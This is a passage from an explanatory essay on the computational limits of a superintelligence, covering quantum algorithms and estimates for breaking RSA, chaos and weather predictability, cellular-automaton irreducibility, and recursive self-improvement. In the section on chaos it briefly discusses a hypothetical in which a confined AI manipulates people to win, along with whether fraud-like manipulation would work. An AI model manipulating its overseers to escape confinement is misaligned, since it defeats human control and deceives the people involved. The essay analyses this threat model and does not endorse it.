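If an AI model that had found weaknesses in other codes spent months on one and found none, that would be stronger evidence that the code is secure than the same failure by a few human experts. CIRG has asked the AI companies to publish what they tried, which codes they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each. Such results would increase confidence that a code is secure against models of similar ability, though a more capable model might still break it.

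## What quantum computers add

Most hardness results count steps on ordinary computers. Quantum computers work differently, and a large one running Shor's algorithm could break codes that no ordinary computer is known to break. Aaronson writes in the banner of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every answer at once, which is a popular explanation of how they work.

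### Amplitudes and interference

Two quantum bits, or qubits, have four possible readings: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Before measurement, their state gives each reading an amplitude, a number that can be negative. Measurement produces only one reading, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and destroys the rest of the state.

Suppose one of the four readings, 10, is the answer to a problem, and the computer has a circuit that checks whether a reading is the answer. The computer can give all four readings an amplitude of 1/2 and run the circuit on them together. In that sense it tries every answer. But measuring the qubits at this point would produce each reading with probability 1/4, which is no better than guessing.

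Instead, the circuit reverses the sign of the answer's amplitude, making it −1/2. The probabilities are still all 1/4. The computer then mixes the amplitudes, so that each new one is half the sum of the other three, minus half the old one:

- For 10, this is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1.
- For each of the others, it is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

The contributions to each wrong reading cancel, while those to the right one add up. Because of this effect, called interference, a measurement now gives 10 with certainty. The quantum computer used the recognizing circuit once, while an ordinary computer might have to use it three times. Quantum algorithms are hard to design because the designer has to make the wrong answers cancel without knowing which ones they are.

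### BQP

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on any instance. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer quickly makes the error negligible. BQP includes P, because a quantum computer can do anything an ordinary one can.

Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed in 1993 that BQP lies inside PSPACE. An ordinary computer can calculate the amplitude of a final reading by adding the contributions from every path that leads to it. There may be exponentially many paths, but the computer can take them one at a time and keep only a running total, so it needs exponential time but only polynomial memory. An ordinary computer can therefore solve any problem a quantum computer can, given enough time.

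Theorists have proved little else about the limits of BQP. Proving that it is larger than P would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which is an open problem. Most theorists expect NP-complete problems to lie outside BQP, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out a fast quantum algorithm for perfect chess on an n × n board, which provably takes ordinary computers exponential time. Such an algorithm would require PSPACE and EXPTIME to be equal, which few theorists believe.

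### Grover's search

In 1996 Lov Grover extended the four-reading example to any number of items, N. The answer's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each round of reversing and mixing at first raises it by about 2/√N. With a million items, it starts at 0.001 and comes close to 1 after about 785 rounds. An ordinary computer would need about 500,000 checks on average. Running Grover's method for another 785 rounds would bring the amplitude back almost to zero.

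No quantum method can do much better. Charles Bennett, Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1994, before Grover found his algorithm, that searching an unstructured list takes about √N steps. *Lecture Notes on Quantum Algorithms for Scientific Computation* (2022) outlines the proof, which compares a real search with a fake one whose recognizing circuit does nothing:

1. The real circuit differs from the fake one only in reversing the sign of the answer's amplitude. Each use can therefore push the two computations apart by at most twice that amplitude.
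2. The squares of all N amplitudes add up to 1. Over k uses they add up to k, so for at least one item the squares add up to at most k/N.
3. The amplitudes of that item then add up to at most k/√N. If it is the answer, the two computations end at most 2k/√N apart.

The fake search can't find the answer, so a real search that succeeds must end in a state far from the fake search's final state, which requires k to be at least about √N. With a million items and 100 uses, the distance is at most 0.2, and the probability of any result differs by at most 0.2 between the two searches.

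This limit is unconditional, so it applies to a superintelligence too. But it covers only problems where a solver can learn about items solely by checking them. A 3-SAT solver can also use information in the formula itself. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) steps to search every assignment of n variables, which is slower than the ordinary method's 2^(0.386n). Combining the two takes about 2^(0.193n) steps, so a solver can handle twice as many variables as the ordinary method in the same number of steps.

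Quantum computers help even less with some problems. *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (2022) notes that their advantage in determining whether a list of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s does not grow with the length of the list. For yes-or-no questions that make sense for every possible list of bits, the largest possible gain is a fourth power, so a quantum computer might need 10 lookups where an ordinary one needs about 10,000. Aaronson highlights a proof, among the results OpenAI released in October 2026, that some questions come close to this limit. An exponential reduction in lookups is possible only if the list is guaranteed to have some special pattern.

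### A search over 2^100 candidates

Grover's algorithm reduces a search over 2^100 candidates to about 2^50 steps, but each step is slow. A typical good qubit makes an error about once in 1,000 operations, so a long computation has to spread each logical qubit, the unit that holds the data, over many physical qubits and check them constantly for errors. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one basic logic operation, the Toffoli gate, would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected machine. An ordinary chip does something comparable in under a nanosecond.

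If checking a candidate takes 100 of these gates, each step takes 17 milliseconds, and 2^50 steps take about 600,000 years. An ordinary processor core might check a candidate in 33 nanoseconds. One core would need 1.3 × 10^15 years for the whole search, but about two billion cores working in parallel would take no longer than the quantum computer.

Splitting the list evenly among 100 quantum computers makes the search only ten times faster, because each machine's search time is proportional to the square root of its share. Christof Zalka proved that no better division of the work exists. Finishing in a year would take about 370 billion quantum computers.

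On the same assumptions, Babbush and colleagues calculated that a problem must run for 2.4 hours before a quadratic gain makes up for the slower steps against one ordinary core, and for about a year against 3,000 cores. For an algorithm with a fourth-power gain, their formula gives about 20 seconds against 3,000 cores. With a quadratic gain, the break-even time is proportional to the square of the quantum step time, so if faster error correction made the steps ten times faster, the break-even time would fall a hundredfold.

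### How Shor's algorithm finds a hidden period

Factoring has a pattern that a quantum computer can exploit. To factor 21, take the powers of 2 and keep the remainders after division by 21:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, 2, 4, …

The sequence repeats every six steps, so 2^6 − 1 is a multiple of 21. This multiple equals (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), or 7 × 9. Euclid's method then finds the factors that 7 and 9 share with 21, which are 7 and 3. Some starting numbers don't work, but trying a few at random soon produces one that does.

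For a 2,048-bit number, the period can have hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer can't list enough of the sequence to see it repeat. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a huge range of exponents at once. If it measures the remainder and gets 4, the exponents left in the superposition are 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on. Measuring the exponent at this point would give a random member of that list, which wouldn't reveal the spacing.

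The computer therefore applies the quantum Fourier transform, which tests the list for every possible frequency. For each frequency, every exponent contributes an arrow whose direction depends on the exponent. The arrows point the same way and add up if the frequency fits the spacing, and otherwise they point in different directions and cancel. A measurement then gives a fraction close to a multiple of 1/6, and a few such results reveal the period.

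This works because every part of the sequence carries the same pattern. In an unstructured search, by contrast, the wrong items contain no information about where the answer is. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in every instance of an NP-complete problem.

### The cost of breaking RSA and elliptic curves

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number fell from about a billion in 2010 to a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) used the same hardware assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million, with a running time of less than a week.

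Part of Gidney's reduction came from better arithmetic. Researchers had assumed that calculating with n-bit numbers required at least n logical qubits. In 2024 three French cryptographers used fewer by working with remainders after division by many small primes, then calculating only a small part of the result. Their method needed about two trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney cut that more than a hundredfold.

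Four estimates from 2026 reduce the required resources further or cover 256-bit elliptic curves, which take fewer operations to break because their keys are shorter. *The Pinnacle Architecture* packs logical qubits more densely by using error-correcting codes that link distant qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues, in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use similar codes on atoms that lasers can move. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting circuits designed to make one of the two main types of error extremely rare. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers but published a cryptographic proof that they have them.

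| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 139,000 | A week |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
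| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The lowest figures rely on hardware that doesn't exist yet. The three-day estimate assumes that the rare type of error occurs in a qubit about once every 100 years, far less often than in any experiment so far. If it occurred once an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate the attack would need about 45,000 qubits. Atom-based machines are also slow. Cain and colleagues assume each round of error checks takes a millisecond, compared with Gidney's microsecond.

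Ordinary computers are also making progress, but they are much further from the target. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second record in 16 days. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers RSA-2048 still out of reach for ordinary computers.

### Today's machines

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured the largest random circuits that leading machines can run successfully. Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 charged atoms as qubits, ran circuits of up to 1,504 operations. Google's Willow reached 216 and an IBM machine 204, though Willow was far faster. On the same scale, factoring RSA-2048 needs about 250 million operations. At the recent rate of improvement, machines without error correction would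 reach that in 2050 at the earliest, and they will probably stop improving before then because errors limit the length of a computation.

Error correction does not yet make large computations possible. When Proctor and colleagues used a simple error-correcting code on Helios, the largest circuit fell to 40 operations on four logical qubits. In *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026), Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski used error-detecting codes to add numbers of up to five bits.

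Storing data is going better. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) protected one logical qubit on Helios with codes of three sizes. Each step up in size reduced the error rate about twelvefold, and the largest code, with 73 physical qubits, had about five errors per million rounds of checks. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only three failures. If the trend continued for six more steps, the rate would fall to about two in a trillion, and each logical qubit would need about 540 physical qubits.

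Lavasani and colleagues worked out the corrections after the experiment, but a long computation needs them while it is running. On December 2, Quantinuum reported a computation on Helios in which graphics processors helped work out the corrections as it ran (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*).

Quantum computers may already outperform ordinary computers on tasks designed to favor them. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a 64-qubit circuit on an IBM machine and collected 1,389 random outputs in under 15 minutes. They estimate that known methods can't simulate the circuit on ordinary computers. But other researchers had simulated an earlier version in about 159 hours of processing on graphics chips, so the group had to rearrange the qubits into a ring to block that method.

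### Molecules and materials

Quantum computers are well suited to simulating other quantum systems. Describing 50 electrons in 50 orbitals exactly can take more than 10^28 numbers, but 100 logical qubits can hold the same state. A quantum computer can also simulate, in polynomial time, how such a system changes under the kinds of forces found in ordinary matter. If an ordinary computer could always do this, it could simulate a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm and factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known classical algorithm can do. This is good evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage on some simulations.

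Chemists more often want a molecule's lowest energy, and researchers dispute whether quantum computers have an advantage in finding it. The main quantum method, phase estimation, starts from an approximation to the lowest-energy state, and its chance of getting the right energy depends on how much the two states overlap. If a molecule had 100 independent parts and the approximation gave each a 90% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about once in 38,000 runs. Finding the lowest energy is QMA-hard in general, so quantum computers probably have no fast way to find a good starting state for every molecule.

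Easy molecules also weaken the case for quantum computers, because classical approximations often work when a good starting state is available. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) compared the two approaches and concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found". Smaller gains remain possible. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) points out that chemists need answers only for molecules of limited size and to limited accuracy, so how fast computing time grows doesn't by itself determine which computer is better.

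Much of the debate concerns FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers have long used it as a target for quantum computers, and Proctor and colleagues estimate that simulating it takes slightly more operations than breaking RSA-2048 encryption. In January 2026, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* reported that ordinary computers had calculated the energy of the standard model of FeMoco to about the accuracy chemists need. The result depends on extrapolating from less exact calculations.

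Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, compared the costs of using quantum and ordinary computers for seven chemical systems. They found that ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the systems even if an hour on a quantum computer cost $7,000, a price they consider optimistic. For the seventh, FeMoco, the cheaper option depended on the ordinary method and the extrapolation used. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (2025) ran an algorithm designed for quantum computers on ordinary processors. Its calculations on light-emitting metal compounds remained manageable up to about 200 logical qubits.

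These results weaken the case for a general exponential advantage in chemistry, but they cover few molecules. The case is stronger for materials whose electrons are changing rapidly, since ordinary approximations tend to get worse over longer simulated times.

### Optimization

The best-known quantum heuristic for optimization is the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA). It alternates between two operations. The first rotates each candidate solution's amplitude by an angle that depends on the solution's quality. The second mixes the amplitudes so that, with well-chosen settings, good solutions reinforce one another.

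The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that QAOA reaches the optimum of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of variables has a random preference for agreeing or disagreeing. A fixed number of rounds is enough to get within a given small percentage of the best value, however many variables there are. QAOA had few guarantees before this, but the proof doesn't show a quantum advantage. Andrea Montanari had already found a fast classical algorithm that gets equally close, if a widely believed assumption about the model is true.

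Experiments are still tiny. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran QAOA on 12 error-corrected logical qubits. Twelve true/false variables have only 4,096 possible combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

Decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a stronger candidate for an exponential advantage. Their main example is a curve-fitting problem in which all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime. At each of a set of points, about half of all values are acceptable. The solver chooses the coefficients of a polynomial so that its value is acceptable at as many points as possible. If there are a tenth as many coefficients as points, an ordinary solver can guarantee acceptable values at a tenth of the points and will get about half of the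 rest by luck, for a total of 55%. The quantum method gets about 72%.

The algorithm uses interference to give better polynomials larger amplitudes. Preparing those amplitudes leaves unwanted information in some of the qubits, which would prevent the interference. Erasing that information is the same task as correcting errors in a damaged message, and engineers have had fast ways to do this for decades when the message is based on polynomials. Jordan and colleagues knew of no method for ordinary computers that matched theirs, but they did not prove that none exists. As with factoring, the gain depends on algebraic structure that most scheduling and routing problems lack.

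### A superintelligence with a quantum computer

A superintelligence with a large quantum computer could break any RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography still in use, and could simulate some molecules and materials that ordinary computers can't. It probably still couldn't solve every large NP-hard problem exactly, or beat the approximation limits that are NP-hard to pass. Grover's algorithm would help it search, but only where the quadratic speedup outweighed the quantum computer's slower steps. Bitcoin mining is a search of this kind, and Babbush and colleagues conclude that quantum computers don't threaten it.

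A superintelligence might not need as large a quantum computer as current estimates suggest. Estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen so far partly because people found better algorithms and error-correcting codes, and a superintelligence could presumably find more. It could also look for hidden patterns in problems that seem to have none, as Claude did in November 2026 when it found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. If it found a fast quantum algorithm for even one NP-complete problem, reductions would extend that algorithm to all the others.

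## Predicting chaotic and irreducible systems

Faster computers and better methods help only when computation is the obstacle. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless, even if a computer solves the equations instantly and exactly. Computational irreducibility, a different obstacle, means that no method can find the outcome of a process much faster than running the process step by step, even from perfect data.

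### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error δ grows to roughly δ·e^(λt) after time t, where the growth rate λ depends on the system. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ·e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, a forecast beyond T is no better than a guess from long-run averages.

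Because the prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement error δ, better measurement extends it slowly. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and each thousandfold improvement adds about ten days.

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three disks. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance d, the ball hits the disk at a point where the surface's angle differs by at least d/2 radians (with d in centimeters). The reflection doubles this difference to at least d, so the two paths separate by at least 5d over the 5 cm to the next disk.

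Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after 12 bounces an error the width of an atom has grown 244 million times, to 2.4 cm, which is enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. By the same formula, a camera that located the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter would allow a forecast of about three bounces. A superintelligence with the best instruments physics allows could predict only about four times as many.

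More computing power has a similarly small effect. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height along with the time step takes 16 times as much computation. If that halves the error, the forecast gains one doubling time. A trillion times more computing power would allow only about ten such halvings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers do now. His example was three bodies orbiting one another under gravity.

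### Lorenz's finite limit

The formula allows a forecast of any length if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that errors in forecasting a large storm system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Errors that are too small to observe soon spoil the forecast of the clouds and then of the storm.

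Suppose a model with perfect observations can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its only errors come from motions smaller than its grid boxes. Halving the width of the boxes captures some of those motions. But if errors in the newly captured motions grow twice as fast, the forecast gains 3.5 days, not seven. The next halving adds 1.75 days. Even after infinitely many halvings, the total is

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

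The total is finite whenever each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide lasts about 0.63 times as long, which would put the limit at 19 days. If errors grew equally fast at every size, each halving would add the same amount of time and there would be no limit, as in the pinball game.

Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way. Palmer connected the question to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI has since solved, but a proof that some flows break down doesn't establish how errors spread through the atmosphere. The main objection to Lorenz's calculation, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing a pattern of turbulence usually associated with three dimensions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest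 that errors in the large-scale pattern, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts.

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days, rather than from theory. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

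### Evidence from AI weather models

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and then predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, usually in steps of 6 to 24 hours. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that the best of them beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. An older estimate held that this kind of forecasting would need 10^30 years of data. It assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day closely resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns and can apply what they learn in one region to another. As with protein folding, the calculation showed only that one method was impractical.

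Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test the two-week limit. They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times, two for each day of 2020. From each state, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast to 14 days.

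The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. Beyond 14 days the adjustments became too small for 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven digits, so Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit numbers for 61 of the dates and extended the forecasts to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness until day 27.5, and beat the unadjusted ones until about day 33.

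The method requires data on the future weather, so it can't make a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that a suitable starting state exists. Finding that state in advance would be extremely hard. When they made small random changes to GraphCast's starting state, the errors doubled about once a day from the third day on. At that rate, an error would grow about 17 million-fold by day 27, so a forecaster would have to know the right starting state almost exactly.

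It's also unclear how much the adjusted states correct errors in the record and how much they compensate for GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim tried the same states in Pangu-Weather, an AI model of a different design. The states reduced its error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), left the starting state unchanged and made small changes to GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts about as much. Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast.

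These models also fail to reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig made the usual initial errors a thousand times smaller. The errors grew explosively at first in a physics-based model, but slowly in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failure in four newer models, which spread errors from small scales to large ones but miss the fast initial growth.

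Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained 12 networks on a simple simulated system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but lacked the explosive growth. Networks that saw everything had it, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. The version that moves in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps showed faster error growth and lasted only 2.0 days. (The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.)

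Vonich and Hakim think the missing growth may mean that small motions affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz supposed. Their adjusted forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not a simulation, for four weeks. But they made the adjustments knowing how the weather turned out, and their model can't represent the process in dispute, so the experiment doesn't refute Lorenz. Useful forecasts now reach about nine or ten days. A superintelligence could perhaps double that, but nobody has found a practical way to go much further.

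### Rule 110

Computational irreducibility is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 110, each cell is either on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbor is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbors are all on. Starting from one cell that is on, the first steps are:

```
Step 0   . . . . #
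Step 1   . . . # #
Step 2   . . # # #
Step 3   . # # . #
Step 4   # # # # #
```

Anyone can copy the starting row exactly, so there is no measurement error. Yet the pattern soon becomes intricate, and nobody knows a general way to find row one million without working through the rows before it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible, and argued that this is why many complex systems seem impossible to predict.

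Other automata have shortcuts. Suppose a cell turns on when exactly one of its two neighbors is on. After 1,024 steps, a cell's state depends on just two cells in the starting row, the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. The cell is on if exactly one of them was on. A person who notices this can replace about a million cell updates with two lookups.

Rule 110 probably has no shortcut like that for every starting row, because Matthew Cook proved that it can simulate any computer program. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting the state of one cell after t steps is P-complete. The problem is in P because a computer can solve it by running the rule, and every other problem in P can be translated into it. If many processors working together could solve it in a time that grew only like a power of log t, they could speed up every polynomial-time computation in the same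 way. Most theorists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

P-completeness doesn't rule out smaller speedups. For example, a computer can calculate in advance what the middle of every possible block of 24 cells will look like after eight steps. There are about 17 million such blocks, and with the results in a table, the computer can jump eight steps at a time.

Irreducibility is also a milder limit than chaos. About t² cells can affect the state of one cell t steps later, so a computer a thousand times faster can predict about 32 times as many steps ahead. In a chaotic system, measuring a thousand times more precisely only extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time. Irreducibility also limits how many steps a computer can predict, rather than how much time those steps cover. If a natural process takes a millisecond per step and a computer can simulate a step in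 a microsecond, the computer can forecast a day of the process in under two minutes.

### Predicting less detail

A forecaster rarely needs to know the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler rules that describe an automaton in less detail. They grouped cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), simplifying the starting row and then running the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying.

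Rule 146 is an example that a reader can check by hand. A cell turns on if it and both neighbors are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbor is on. The pattern looks random, but a simplified description that records only whether each block of three cells is full, meaning all on, follows an easy rule. A block is full three steps later only if it and both neighboring blocks are full now. This is because three neighboring cells can all be on only if those three and the cell on each side were all on one step earlier. Three steps earlier, all nine cells centered on them must have been on.

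Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified rules for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including at least one, Rule 110, that can imitate any computer. Its simplified version is predictable. So a system that is irreducible in detail can still be predictable in outline, but the outline may leave out what the forecaster wanted to know. In Rule 146, for example, most blocks in a random row aren't full at the start, and the simplified forecast is eventually only that no block is full.

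According to *Prediction* (2010), each of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but an engineer can still predict the air's pressure and temperature. AI weather models similarly learn the average effect of small motions without tracking them.

### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger concludes from pinball that no intelligence can plan well where it can't predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) extends the argument to people. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, so some human behavior may be unpredictable even in principle, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within about a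 second. It dismisses as ridiculous a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and, through a long chain of events, leads to the AI's victory.

The objection to that story is sound, because the AI would have to foresee every step without being able to correct anything along the way. The claim about manipulation is weaker. A fraudster doesn't need to predict a victim's brain activity, only that enough people will fall for the trick.

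Pinball is also a poor example of a low ceiling on skill. Heninger acknowledges that professional players mostly avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that bring it back. A reply to the forum copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until fatigue stops them.

The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. People can plan because parts of the world are regular, and the post argues that there is no good reason to think they have found all the regularities. That is a fair reply, though it gives no estimate of how many are left to find.

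Past the horizon, a planner can often use probabilities instead. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 40 of them predict a flood in the same valley, a relief agency can send supplies before the flood is certain, and Palmer reports that agencies now do this. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people do. They warn that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

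A planner can also choose designs that keep chaos from mattering. City planners, for example, try to keep traffic flowing smoothly so that it doesn't become chaotic.

### Control instead of prediction

Frequent measurement can make a long forecast unnecessary. Suppose an object's distance from its target doubles every second, and a sensor measures that distance to within 1 mm. After a single measurement, a 1 mm error grows to about a meter in ten seconds. If a controller instead measures the distance every second and pushes the object to cancel the predicted drift, only the measurement error remains, and it doubles to at most 2 mm before the next measurement. The object stays within 2 mm of the target indefinitely, and the controller only has to forecast one second ahead.

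In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed that very small pushes can control a chaotic system. Such a system keeps passing close to repeating paths, which it would follow forever if the slightest disturbance didn't knock it off. The controller waits until the system comes near one of these paths, then slightly adjusts a setting, such as a voltage, each time the system begins to drift away. The method can work from measurements alone, without the system's equations. Within months, physicists had used it to hold a real chaotic system on one repeating path and switch it to another at will.

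Speed can also make up for poor prediction. A commenter on Heninger's post gives the example of fusion reactors, where the hot gas would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't keep correcting it. Another example is a pendulum that stays balanced upside down, without any measurement, if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

Weather is much harder to control. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed running many forecasts, picking the best and worst outcomes, and using the difference between them to design a small push. They tested this on Lorenz's simple three-variable model from 1963, which switches unpredictably between two kinds of motion. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeats the test with a different way of choosing the pushes. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), which studies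 the problem for tropical storms, reports that as of October 2025 nobody had published a trial of the approach on a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) finds that small, well-timed pushes can prevent extremes in another simple model, but that model leaves out the physics of cloud seeding and other real interventions.

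Governments have tried larger interventions in the weather. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) mentions Project Stormfury, in which American aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them, and a Japanese program that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050.

The sensitivity that would let a small push divert a storm also makes the effect of the push hard to control. A disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat may change the weather two weeks later, but a superintelligence couldn't choose the change if the disturbance were smaller than the errors in its measurements. To steer a storm, it would need a dense network of sensors and a way to act on the atmosphere repeatedly as the storm developed.

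## Whether building a smarter mind is itself intractable

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces today's idea of an intelligence explosion to him. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, and each round of improvement makes the next faster or larger. Critics reply that designing a mind may itself be a hard problem, in which case each round would bring less improvement than the one before.

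### Naam's model

Ramez Naam made this objection in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) praised and then disputed the posts in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. In Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, Naam says he is certain that smarter machines are possible in principle, but that they are much harder to build than enthusiasts believe.

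Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. A mind of level 2 can do twice as much as a mind of level 1, but that is only enough to design a mind of level √2 (about 1.41), which is about 70% as intelligent as its designer. Gwern objects that this can't be literally true, because the designer could easily copy itself and get a successor that is just as intelligent. The rule also implies that a team of level 1 could never have built the level 2 mind that the example starts with.

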